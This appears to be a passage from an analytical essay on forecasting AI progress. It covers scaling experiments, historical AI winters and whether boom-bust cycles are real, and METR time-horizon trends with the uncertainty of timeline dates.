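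Both forecasts assume that algorithms keep improving at the same rate when compute growth slows. But *My picture of the present in AI* points out that researchers also need compute to test new ideas. In the extreme case where algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, the split no longer affects the forecast. With 2.5-fold compute growth, both explanations would give a doubling time of about 7 months.

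### Experiments in which the researcher sets the compute

The best evidence that compute improves models comes from scaling experiments rather than historical data. Researchers train a series of models with the same design and different amounts of compute, then measure each model's loss on text it has not seen. Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the best-known early results in 2020. The loss falls as a power of compute, with exponents that Douglas and Verstyuk put between about 0.05 and 0.15, depending on the task and the model. Ten times as much compute therefore removes between 11% and 29% of the loss that training can remove.

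The objection about spurious regression doesn't apply here because researchers choose the compute for each run, so no outside trend can drive both compute and loss. They can train the largest model first or train all the models in the same week. Each run also starts from a new random seed, so an unlucky run doesn't affect the next one. Researchers can also test the curve by training a larger model and checking whether its loss matches the curve's prediction.

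Scaling experiments can be wrong for other reasons. The 2020 results suggested that developers should spend most additional compute on larger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that the amount of data should grow as fast as model size, and developers changed how they trained their models.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used the same kind of control to study algorithms. They took publicly available training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them with equal compute, and tested the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Because they could train a 2019 recipe on 2025 data, they could separate the effects of recipes and data, which had both improved over the same years. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7.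 The combined reduction is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

This is far below the sixfold estimate from historical data, but the two figures measure different things. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, less than a millionth of what a frontier model uses, and studied only pretraining. Any method whose advantage grows with scale will look weaker in such small models. Patel and Han also argue that new model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that a comparison at equal compute leaves out. They think better data, however, may matter less for large models.

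The larger gap is between loss and useful ability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should track progress by perplexity, a measure equivalent to loss. Kaplan agrees that loss is good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it does not capture the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. The Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for several OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI:

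| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their scores differ by about a year's progress at the pace since 2024. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. A scaling curve could therefore have predicted every loss in the table correctly and still given the wrong ranking of the models by score.

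A change in how fast loss falls does not reliably carry over to capability scores either. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined lines to OpenAI's published figures and found that log perplexity had fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as before. The best public ECI score, however, rose at almost the same rate in the first half of 2026 as in the year before. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic set the latest ECI record and OpenAI measured perplexity on its own code. Still, an analyst who converted the faster fall in loss directly into a faster rise in capability would have forecast a jump that the public scores up to August do not show.

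## AI winters and the idea of a boom-and-bust cycle

People who doubt that AI's growth will last often point to its history. In the usual account, the first boom began when the field got its name in 1956 and ended in a winter from 1974 to about 1981. The second boom ended in another winter, from 1987 to 1993. *Artificial intelligence adoption in the physical sciences, natural sciences, life sciences* (Hajkowicz, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) calls this the dominant narrative and notes that most histories blame hype. In these accounts, researchers promised too much, and funders withdrew when the results fell short. The first winter supposedly began with a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill, who attacked AI research in Britain. The second followed the collapse of the market for expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists.

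Two downturns and a third boom look like a cycle, but they are evidence of one only if both downturns really happened and two are enough to tell a cycle from chance.

### The evidence for two winters

In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian of computing Thomas Haigh argues that the first AI winter did not happen. The ACM is a professional society for computer scientists. Its special interest group on AI, SIGART, had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out in 1973 and 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership grew by about 23% a year in what should have been the worst of the winter, compared with about 19% a year over the previous four years. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became more common throughout the 1970s in Google's collection of digitised books. Its growth had stalled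 in the mid-1960s, which most histories describe as a golden age.

Membership figures don't measure funding, and Haigh gives no funding totals for the 1970s. Some laboratories did lose support. Britain's research council had commissioned Lighthill's report to justify cutting off a single laboratory in Edinburgh, but Haigh finds it unclear whether the report led to a wider collapse. In 1973 the US Congress, worried about military influence on universities, barred the military research agency ARPA from funding work without a direct military use. That would have threatened AI grants even if the research had been going well. The cuts fell hardest on a few famous laboratories, whose researchers later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. A history based on their memories relies on an unrepresentative sample, as does a trend line based only on the largest training runs.

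Haigh does accept the second winter, but his column *How the AI Boom Went Bust* describes a slump of two decades, much longer than the six years usually given. By 2010, books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as they had at the peak in the 1980s, and mentions were still falling. *Between the Booms* adds that attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell until about 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s.

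But part of this decline was a change of name. Neural network researchers called their field machine learning, and companies that had sold expert systems now sold "business logic". In a count of the phrase "artificial intelligence", both changes look like a loss of activity.

Hajkowicz and colleagues used a broader definition. They searched the titles, abstracts and keywords of 137 million publications from 1960 to 2021 for 214 phrases, which cover subfields such as computer vision and pattern recognition. Their results differ sharply from Haigh's:

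| Measure | Around the first winter | Around the second winter |
|---|---|---|
| SIGART membership | Nearly tripled from 1973 to 1978 | – |
| "Artificial intelligence" in books | Rose through the 1970s | Fell by more than two thirds from the 1980s peak to 2010 |
| Attendance at AI conferences | – | Fell from 1986 to about 1999 |
| AI share of computer science publications | 3.7% in 1970, 1.9% in 1980 | 6.9% in 1990, 12.4% in 2000 |

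Haigh's figures show a second winter and no first one, while the publication figures suggest the opposite. Neither set is necessarily wrong. AI's share of papers can halve while the number of AI papers holds steady, if the whole field doubles. Computer science was growing fast in the 1970s, with American universities awarding about six times as many degrees in it at the end of the decade as at the start. The list of phrases is also recent and may miss terms that researchers used in 1970. As for the second winter, the publication figures give one value per decade, which could hide a dip of a few years in the early 1990s but could hardly hide a two-decade collapse in AI research.

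The evidence for a boom-and-bust cycle also depends on the country. Haigh notes that AI publications and funding in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and that English-language histories treat AI as almost entirely British and American.

The fall in money and enthusiasm after 1987 is well documented for the United States, at least for work sold as AI. The first winter hurt some laboratories, but there is only weak evidence that the field as a whole shrank.

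### What published timelines add

Many writers have drawn AI's history as a wavy line. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, collected 16 such drawings from papers, blogs and talks, converted each to a "temperature" between −10 and +10, and combined them. They report that the drawings show a winter from 1995 to 2010. Hajkowicz and colleagues have the second winter ending in 1993, two years before that period starts, and Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, has it ending in the mid-1990s. Writers agree that there was a second winter, but an analyst measuring the length of the cycle could choose an end date anywhere from 1993 to about 2010.

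None of the 16 drawings includes the Semantic Web, a project to label the content of web pages so that software agents could reason about it and act for their users. The 2001 article that launched the project has more than 30,000 citations, and research on the Semantic Web boomed during the supposed winter. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen think historians overlooked it partly because the standard classification of computer science puts it under information systems.

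The combined drawing is also a poor guide to how severe any winter was. Each drawing's highest point becomes +10 and its lowest becomes −10, so a writer who drew a dip of 10% and one who drew a dip of 90% can end up with equally severe winters. The 16 drawings are also not independent measurements, because writers learn the story from each other. Haigh suspects that the idea of a 1970s winter comes more from online summaries, including Wikipedia's, than from scholarly history.

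### Waves from random numbers

In the 1920s many economists believed in regular business cycles. The American economist Henry Moore, for example, proposed an eight-year cycle and traced it to the weather. Eugen Slutsky asked whether waves needed a regular cause. He took the last digits of the numbers drawn in a Soviet government lottery and added them ten at a time, moving along one digit each time. The sums rose and fell much as an economy does. He published the result in Russian in 1927 and later in English, as *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes* (Slutzky, 1937).

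The digits of π show the same effect. They follow from a formula, but they behave like random numbers in the usual tests, and anyone can check the sums. The first ten digits after the decimal point are 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3 and 5, which add up to 41. Dropping the 1 at the start and adding the next digit, 8, gives 48, and so on. These are some of the first 50 sums:

| Position | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
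|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of ten digits | 41 | 63 | 58 | 41 | 44 | 47 | 53 | 57 | 53 | 40 | 48 |

The series has a boom that peaks at 63, a slump to 41, a second boom that also peaks at 63 (at position 38) and a slump to 40. The peaks are 33 positions apart and the slumps 30, but these intervals don't predict the next peak or slump. If each position were a year, someone might well announce a cycle of about 30 years, with the next peak due at position 71 and the next slump at 75. The sum instead falls to 35, its lowest value so far, at position 68 and is 58 at position 75.

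The waves appear because neighbouring sums share nine of their ten digits. Their correlation is 0.9, and it falls by 0.1 for each further step between sums, reaching zero at ten steps. A run of high digits therefore keeps the sum high for several steps, and the sum falls as those digits drop out.

AI funding could work similarly. Suppose each digit stands for one year's luck, such as a discovery, a failed project or a change of government, and the effects last for ten years. Funding in any year is then the sum of the last ten years' luck. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen describe AI's history as many overlapping hype cycles, one or more for each technique. If techniques come into fashion at random dates and stay in fashion for about a decade, adding up their hype cycles is very close to Slutsky's experiment.

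Economists have read Slutsky's result in two ways, which Barnett (2006), in *Chancing an interpretation*, calls "statistical" and "real". On the statistical reading, the arithmetic creates the waves, as it would if an analyst smoothed yearly funding figures with a moving average. On the real reading, the economy itself adds up shocks, so its booms and recessions are genuine. Mahon and Davies (2009), in *The Meaning of Slutsky*, think Slutsky favoured the real reading. On either reading, the waves do not show when the next slump will come.

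Slutsky also plotted a stretch of his sums beside an index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877, and the two lines look very similar. He chose the stretch and gave each line its own scale, so the resemblance shows only that random sums can look like a business cycle. The economist Edward Prescott based a classroom task on this, *Slutsky Exercise*, in which every student flips a coin 160 times, sums the results, and gets different waves from everyone else.

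### Cycles created by removing a trend

An analyst can also create a cycle by subtracting a trend. The gaps between the data and the best-fitting straight line must average zero and have no upward or downward trend. If the gaps changed sign only once, a line with a different slope would fit better. So unless the data lie exactly on the line, the gaps must change sign at least twice, which produces at least one boom between two slumps or one slump between two booms.

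The publication data provide an example. An exponential trend fitted to AI's share of computer science publications, using one value per decade, gives these results:

| Year | AI share | Fitted trend | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.7% | 2.5% | +50% |
| 1980 | 1.9% | 3.9% | −51% |
| 1990 | 6.9% | 6.2% | +12% |
| 2000 | 12.4% | 9.8% | +27% |
| 2010 | 16.0% | 15.4% | +4% |
| 2020 | 22.7% | 24.4% | −7% |

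The gaps form a wave with a boom around 2000 and a mild slump in 2020. But AI conferences had only just passed their low point in 2000, and in 2020 AI research was growing faster than ever. Hajkowicz and colleagues found that the number of AI publications rose by 26% a year over the last five years of their data, compared with an average of 17% before that. The 2020 slump is only a dip below the trend line, and nobody's funding or research depended on that line.

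The problem is worse if the series is a random walk. In 1981 Charles Nelson and Heejoon Kang showed that subtracting a fitted line from a random walk tends to leave a cycle about five sixths as long as the record. Seventy years of data would typically produce a cycle of nearly 60 years, and 36 years of data would produce one of 30. One way to check whether a cycle is real is therefore to add more data, because a cycle that comes from the fitted line will get longer and a real one will not.

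More flexible trends don't solve the problem. Many economists use the Hodrick–Prescott filter, which draws a smooth curve through the data instead of a straight line, but James Hamilton argued in 2018 that it also produces regular patterns from random walks. Its estimates are especially unreliable for the latest years, because the curve there will shift as new data arrive, and those are the years someone would look at to judge whether AI is in a bubble. Hamilton recommended comparing each value with a forecast based on data from two years earlier, which for a random walk amounts to measuring the change over two years.

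### What two or three dates can show

If AI winters are periodic, they should come at regular intervals. The winters that began in 1974 and 1987 give only one interval, of 13 years, and any two events fit a perfect cycle because there is no second interval to compare. A 13-year cycle would have brought new winters in 2000 and 2013, but conference attendance was just starting to recover in 2000, and 2013 was the year after AlexNet set off the current boom.

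A third date makes a test possible, but a very weak one. If winters start at random, with the same chance every year, two successive intervals will be within about 10% of each other one time in twenty. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate can therefore detect a cycle only when the intervals are that similar. If winters really are cyclical and the intervals typically vary by a quarter of their average length, the test will miss the cycle about 78% of the time. Even if they typically vary by only a tenth, it will miss the cycle about half the time.

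American funding for machine translation largely ended after an official report in 1966 questioned whether it could work, and this could be counted as a third winter. The intervals between winters would then be eight and 13 years. Random timing would produce intervals at least as similar about 24% of the time, so there is no evidence of a fixed period. The test has low power, so there is no good evidence against one either.

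Tests that use every year of a funding series, not only the dates of its slumps, face Slutsky's problem. The standard method in his day, Arthur Schuster's periodogram, measured how well waves of each length fitted a series. The test assumed independent observations, so researchers could mistake chance waves in correlated data for a strict cycle. Slutsky added that real series are "seldom long enough" to distinguish the two.

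Chauvet (2018), in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, claims a more regular pattern, in which early successes lead to philosophical criticism and then to unexpected difficulties, "almost to the clock". The paper places the waves of criticism in 1958, 1988 and 2018. These dates are exactly 30 years apart, so the pattern would easily pass the test.

However, the first date, 1958, does not match the main evidence for it. The main critic Chauvet cites for that date is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* came out in 1965. Chauvet also says Dreyfus entered the debate in the early sixties. With 1965 as the start, the intervals are 23 and 30 years, and random dates would be at least that evenly spaced about 13% of the time. The last date is simply the year in which Chauvet was writing.

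Chauvet also mentions Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 attack on early neural networks and Lighthill's 1973 report, which don't fit the pattern. The more such events there are, the easier it is to find three evenly spaced ones. Ten randomly dated critiques contain 120 possible sets of three, and about six will pass the test by chance.

The third wave did not fit the cycle either. Critics questioned deep learning in 2018, but the predicted stagnation has not followed. Chauvet's cycle was also a cycle of debate from the start, so even if it were regular, it would not show that funding rises and falls regularly.

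### Hype, overinvestment and disappointment

The best argument for a recurring pattern in AI funding is that a mechanism would produce it. A new technique does well in demonstrations, and researchers and companies make large promises about it. Investors fund it partly because others are doing so. When the technique proves less useful than they expected, investors withdraw at around the same time, and even work that never depended on the technique loses support.

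Expert systems fit this description closely. According to Senator, companies were investing about $1 billion a year in them by 1985. The best-known system, XCON, worked out which components the computer maker DEC needed for each order. DEC reported that XCON and a related system saved over $40 million a year. But expert systems failed on cases their rules didn't cover, and they could not learn. Haigh reports that DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems by 1989, and few other companies could afford that. Meanwhile, makers of specialised AI workstations lost customers to cheaper general-purpose machines.

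At a conference in 1984, when expert-system companies were multiplying, the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case for the next five years in which military projects would disappoint, start-ups would fail, funding would disappear and researchers would rename their projects. He called this scenario unlikely, but Haigh says it happened just as he described. McDermott reasoned from the gap between promises and results, without assuming anything about how long booms last.

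This is good evidence for one bubble, but weaker evidence that AI is bound to repeat it. Congress's restrictions on ARPA also contributed to AI's problems in the 1970s, and the Reagan-era budget cuts contributed to the second winter. Other technologies went through the same early stages without a bust. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which also began with bold, disputed ideas and start-ups linked to universities. Relational databases did not crash, and Oracle and its rivals became a permanent part of business computing. A study of only the technologies that crashed would miss such cases and wrongly suggest that hype always ends in a crash.

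Senator allows for this by giving three ways a boom can end. In the first, disillusionment, money and interest collapse, as they did with expert systems. In the second, realism, the boom deflates slowly as people learn what the technology is good for. In the third, which Senator calls an explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did despite the crash of the late-1990s boom. The mechanism explains how the first ending happens, but it doesn't let us predict which ending a given boom will have.

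In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, Haigh writes that governments funded most 20th-century AI and few people used it outside laboratories, whereas today's AI depends on investors and is widely used. A few officials can no longer cut off most of the field's money, but investors could panic and withdraw theirs. Hajkowicz and colleagues doubted in 2023 that another winter was imminent, partly because the current surge in research is much larger and broader than earlier ones and computing is cheaper. The breadth of the surge is a reasonable ground for confidence, since a failure in one application need not affect the others, but its size alone is not, because a larger boom can also lead to a larger decline.

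### A model of boom and bust

Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, turned a version of this story into equations. For a single technology they track the supply x, the demand y and the investment z, where a prime stands for the rate of change:

x′ = bz − dx

y′ = ry(1 − y/u) − αxy

z′ = αxy − cz

Investment creates supply, which wears out at rate d. Demand grows towards the capacity of the market, u, but falls as supply satisfies it. Sales attract new investment, which fades at rate c. The parameter α determines how strongly sales reduce demand and attract investment. When α is moderate, the market settles down. Above a threshold, investment responds too strongly and too late. Supply keeps growing after buyers have what they want, sales and investment collapse, and demand recovers before new supply is ready. The technology then goes through regular booms and busts without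 an outside shock.

With the paper's parameter values, the threshold is about 0.005. Linearising the equations at that threshold gives a cycle of about 450 time units. Roman and Bertolotti chose the values to illustrate typical behaviour, not to match a real industry, so a time unit has no fixed length. The cycle would last nearly nine years if a unit were a week and 37 years if it were a month.

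The full model links ten technologies in a network, each to about five others. A technology's market capacity grows when its neighbours are in greater demand, at a speed set by the diffusion rate σ, and never shrinks. Capacity growth can make a stable market unstable, because the threshold for α is inversely proportional to capacity. The single-technology formula implies that a technology with α = 0.001, a fifth of the original threshold, becomes unstable once its capacity has grown from 100 to about 500.

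In the simulations, a low diffusion rate with this α led to a steady state, while a rate five times higher led to chaotic booms and busts. "Chaotic" means that the swings follow fixed rules but are irregular, and that tiny differences in the starting point grow over time. Each boom and each bust was generally larger than the one before.

The model therefore predicts that heavy investment or fast diffusion makes busts more likely and more severe, but not when the next one will come. Even someone who knew the equations exactly could not forecast far ahead without measuring the starting point almost perfectly. Roman and Bertolotti write that they "do not suggest inevitability".

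Their evidence that AI behaves this way is thin. The αxy terms come from predator-prey models, which are well known for producing oscillations. The model therefore shows that these assumptions are enough to produce booms and busts, but not that they hold for AI. The main comparison with real booms and busts uses sales of NFTs, a type of digital collectible, from 2017 to 2021. It rests on a visual resemblance, which is weak evidence because Slutsky's lottery digits also resembled the English economy.

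One result may be an artifact of the simulation. Roman and Bertolotti report that the chaotic phase ends with demand collapsing to zero. The equations as printed don't allow a permanent collapse, because when demand is close to zero, investment and supply shrink and demand starts to grow again. Rounding or the size of the time steps could have reduced demand to exactly zero, from which it couldn't recover.

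Roman and Bertolotti's policy advice also seems to conflict with their results. They recommend open standards and knowledge-sharing to spread innovation, but faster diffusion is one of the two causes of chaos in their model. They answer that openness can also make the network less dependent on a few hubs, which raises the threshold for instability. Whether openness makes the network more or less stable overall would depend on which effect is stronger.

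A mechanism can recur without a fixed period. Economists before Slutsky compared the economy to a rocking horse that someone hits with a club at irregular times, and Ragnar Frisch built a model on this idea in 1933. The horse swings in its own way, but without new blows it would stop after two or three swings. In AI, overinvestment could be the horse, and discoveries, wars and budget decisions could be the blows. If so, an analyst judging the risk of another winter should compare investment with the revenue and results it produces, because the number of years since the last winter contains little information about that risk.

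### Money and attention compared with capability

All the possible evidence for a cycle in AI so far is based on measures of money, people, publications or words. AI capabilities do not necessarily rise and fall with these measures, and they did not during the second AI winter.

In 1984 an IBM system could transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe needed a night to process each sentence. By the end of the 1990s, ordinary personal computers could transcribe continuous speech. In 1988 Judea Pearl published the main work on Bayesian networks, a way for computers to reason with probabilities. Neural networks from Bell Labs were reading handwritten digits in commercial cheque-processing machines by 1996, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. Haigh thinks the loss of faith in older approaches made room for new ones. Much of this work was not called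 AI, which is one reason timelines of AI leave it out.

Large investments in AI can also produce little capability. Doug Lenat's Cyc project set out in the 1980s to give a computer common sense by writing down everyday knowledge, and it had more than $500 million and 400 researchers. Lenat planned for the system to learn by reading on its own, but it never did. IBM later lost billions of dollars trying to turn its quiz-winning system Watson into a healthcare business.

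The data on training compute don't show an obvious winter either. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a single trend to the years before 2010, which include both downturns, but they had too few systems to detect a pause of a few years.

The second winter may still have delayed progress. Haigh found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses, but grants became harder to get, which meant fewer openings for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. The method Hinton and others used to train neural networks appeared in *Nature* in 1986, but the networks stayed marginal until the 2010s. They also needed far more data and computing power than anyone had in 1986, so it is unclear how much sooner more funding would have produced the breakthrough.

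A collapse in funding would probably slow progress in capability more directly today than in the 1990s. Researchers then could develop leading methods on fairly modest computers, while part of the recent progress has come from training runs that only a few companies can afford. If investors stopped paying for larger runs, that part would slow almost at once.

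## What the tests do to forecasts of timelines

Many forecasts of when AI will reach some milestone, usually called timelines, extend METR's trend. The forecaster picks a threshold, counts the doublings still needed and multiplies by the doubling time. Treating the trend as a random walk instead of as fixed barely changes the central date but can double the range of dates around it.

### From a doubling time to a date

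The threshold here is a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, so 3.8 doublings remained. The table compares three doubling times, the slowest of which comes from METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
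| 7 months | Original paper, models since 2019 | 27 months | April 2028 |
| 131 days | January 2026 revision, models since 2023 | 16 months | June 2027 |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 14 months | March 2027 |

The starting point can affect such dates more than the slope does, though most arguments about them concern the slope. METR's 95% interval for the middle doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which gives a date between March and October 2027. The interval for Opus 4.6's horizon is 5.3 to 66 hours, which gives a date between July 2026 and November 2027 if the doubling time is fixed at 131 days.

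The required reliability matters about as much. Opus 4.6 could do tasks only a little over an hour long with 80% reliability. Reaching month-long tasks at that reliability takes about 7.2 doublings instead of 3.8. At 131 days per doubling, this moves the date from June 2027 to September 2028.

In METR's November update, the longest horizon was about 40 hours, which leaves 2.1 doublings to go. Counting from 20 November, the fastest rate now gives July 2027 and the slowest gives February 2028. The fast forecast is more than three months later than before, and the slow one is more than two months earlier. Restarting from the latest value assumes a random walk, because under a fixed trend the old date would stand.

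The last doublings may also differ from the earlier ones. Cotra points out that people can rarely split an hour of debugging between them but can often divide a month-long project into smaller pieces. In the extreme case, an AI that reliably did 80-hour tasks could work through projects of any length. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project well might itself take two months. To the extent it did work, horizons would rise very quickly once they passed a few weeks, and a line fitted to shorter tasks would give too late a date.

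### METR's trend as a random walk

The error formula from technology prices can be applied to METR's data with an adjustment for the uneven gaps between models. The next table uses eight record-setting models. The horizons come from METR's January 2026 revision, except that the last two include its March correction. The table omits a few records from 2024 because the January article gave no revised figures for them.

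| Model | Released | Horizon in minutes | Gain in doublings | Expected gain | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 3.6 | 0.04 | 1.72 | −1.68 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 | 0.47 | 1.37 | −0.90 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 3.58 | 2.08 | +1.50 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 1.01 | 0.37 | +0.64 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
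| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 293 | 0.45 | 0.79 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 719 | 1.30 | 0.53 | +0.77 |

The drift is the total gain divided by the total time: 7.68 doublings in 2.9 years, or 2.65 a year. The expected gain over each gap is the drift times the gap's length. Under a random walk, the variance of a surprise is proportional to the gap, so we divide each squared surprise by its gap in years before averaging. We divide the sum by six instead of seven because the drift comes from the same data. This gives a shock size K of about 1.6 doublings for a one-year gap.

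The error formula, with 2.9 years in place of the number of past changes, gives a typical error of 1.8 doublings for a forecast one year ahead, or a factor of 3.6 in either direction. The central forecast for February 2027 is 75 hours, with a one-standard-deviation range of 21 to 268 hours. K is estimated with only six degrees of freedom, so it could easily be 1 or 3.

Measurement error makes K too large, because overestimating one model's horizon produces two false shocks, one up and one down. Short gaps between models make this worse. For example, 51 days separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from o3, and scaling that step up to a year multiplies its variance by seven.

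METR's intervals imply a standard error of about half a doubling for most of these models and 0.9 for Opus 4.6. If the errors were independent, they would account for nearly 90% of the variance used to calculate K, and the true K would be about 0.5. But the errors are not fully independent, because the models attempted the same tasks, and any error that all the horizons share cancels out of the gains. The true K is therefore probably between 0.5 and 1.6. A list of records also leaves out every disappointing model, which biases the estimate of K downward.

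A smaller K narrows the forecast less than one might expect, because the forecaster still doesn't know Opus 4.6's exact horizon. The table gives the typical error in doublings for three versions of the calculation. The second uses the smaller K and adds METR's measurement errors in the first and last horizons. The third fits an ordinary straight line to the same eight points.

| Years ahead | Random walk, all scatter treated as shocks | Random walk, noise treated separately | Fixed trend |
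|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 3.3 | 2.3 |

The first and last columns give very different ranges for when the horizon reaches a month (167 hours). Under the random walk, the central date is July 2027 and the one-standard-deviation band runs from December 2026 to December 2028. Under the fixed trend, the central date is August 2027 and the band runs from March 2027 to February 2028. The narrower band depends on each model's deviation from the line being independent of the previous model's, which eight points cannot confirm. It also does not account for the possible break in 2024.

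METR's November update allows one check of these forecasts. For 20 November, the random walk gives a central forecast of 51 hours and the fixed trend gives 39. Either process could easily have produced the reported figure of about 40 hours. It is close to the fixed trend but only about a third of a doubling below the random walk's forecast, and METR measured it on new tasks.

### Forecasts against outcomes

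On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Three weeks later Anthropic released Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was 12 hours. In March Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

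With a few weeks of the year left, Cotra's January forecast looks more accurate than her March correction. The measured horizon of 40 hours is 0.7 doublings above her January median and 1.3 below her March guess. Six more weeks at METR's latest rate would raise it to only about 52 hours. An unmeasured model could be well ahead of that, though, so the March correction may still prove right.

The correction shows how restarting a trend from a noisy measurement can mislead a forecaster. Starting from 12 hours, ten more months at METR's rate for models since 2024 would give roughly 130 hours. But Opus 4.6's gain was only 0.77 doublings larger than the drift predicts, which is less than one standard error of its measurement. Cotra also had other reasons to revise, such as AI agents that had written a compiler and ported a large game. By May, METR had added a warning to its chart that measurements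 above 16 hours were unreliable.

The forecasts in a rough poll of METR staff in late 2025 were also on the low side. On average, the dozen or so respondents gave a 68% chance that the horizon would exceed 16 hours by the end of 2026, but only a 29% chance that it would exceed 32 hours.

A post on an internet forum in early 2026 instead forecast a slowdown. It attributed the fast growth since 2024 to reinforcement learning, which had started from a small share of training compute and could therefore expand very quickly for a while. Once reinforcement learning made up a large share, the post predicted, horizons would return to doubling every seven months, perhaps by the end of 2026. METR's figure of 3.6 months is evidence against this, but it is not decisive because it describes a trend over many models and not the latest months alone. From Opus 4.6 to the November update, the horizon doubled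 only about once every five and a half months. But that figure falls to a little over three months if Opus 4.6's true horizon was at the bottom of its interval, and the horizon did not grow at all if it was at the top, so the data cannot show whether growth slowed during 2026.

Forecasters have also had to revise in the other direction. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) looked back on arguments that horizons might already have reached eight hours by then, whereas GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Progress that year had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. A later post, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, raised its author's probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

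A record this short is weak evidence of anyone's skill. The outcome should land above a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 80th percentile one time in five, and above the median twice in a row one time in four. Adding forecasters helps less than it seems, because they all predict the same series from the same evidence. If the errors of n forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, they contain as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent errors. At a correlation of 0.8, ten forecasters' errors contain as much information as about 1.2 independent errors. Nearly all forecasters can therefore look too cautious after one surprising model and too bold after one quiet half-year.

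### What timeline models add to the trend

A trend in time horizons can be used to predict when AI will reach a given horizon. To predict when some change in the world will happen, a forecaster also has to decide what that change requires. The best-known formal attempt to do this is the AI Futures Model, from the non-profit behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. One of its milestones is the automated coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

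The original version of the model used METR's horizons to estimate how much effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) an automated coder would need. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project calls this method's weaknesses "huge". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree about whether successive doublings become easier.

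That second assumption can affect the forecast more than the slope does. Suppose the horizon is now 12 hours, the next doubling takes four months, and the threshold is ten doublings away, at about six years of human work. If every doubling takes equally long, the horizon reaches the threshold in 40 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes 26 months, and if each takes 10% more, it takes 64. Moss found that METR's data are hardly enough to distinguish such curves. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note by Thomas Kwa, changing this one parameter could move the AI Futures Model's date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

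Changing the tasks used to measure progress also changes the forecast dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The first reason it lists is the switch to METR's January task collection, on which progress over the same years looks faster.

Kwa's model leaves time horizons out and has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its two equations are

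S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v(log(CS) − log E))

S is algorithmic efficiency and S′ is its rate of growth. C is compute, L is the number of human researchers, and f is the share of AI research and development (R&D) that AI can do. As f rises, researchers concentrate on the remaining tasks, so the labour term L/(1 − f) grows. The exponent β determines how much harder each improvement makes the next. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is the speed at which further gains turn into automation.

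Kwa took most of the parameter values from other models and from asking around, and calls them educated guesses. Efficiency initially grows fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. To raise automation from 50% of tasks to 73%, effective compute has to grow 67-fold at the slow end of Kwa's range for v and 4.5-fold at the fast end.

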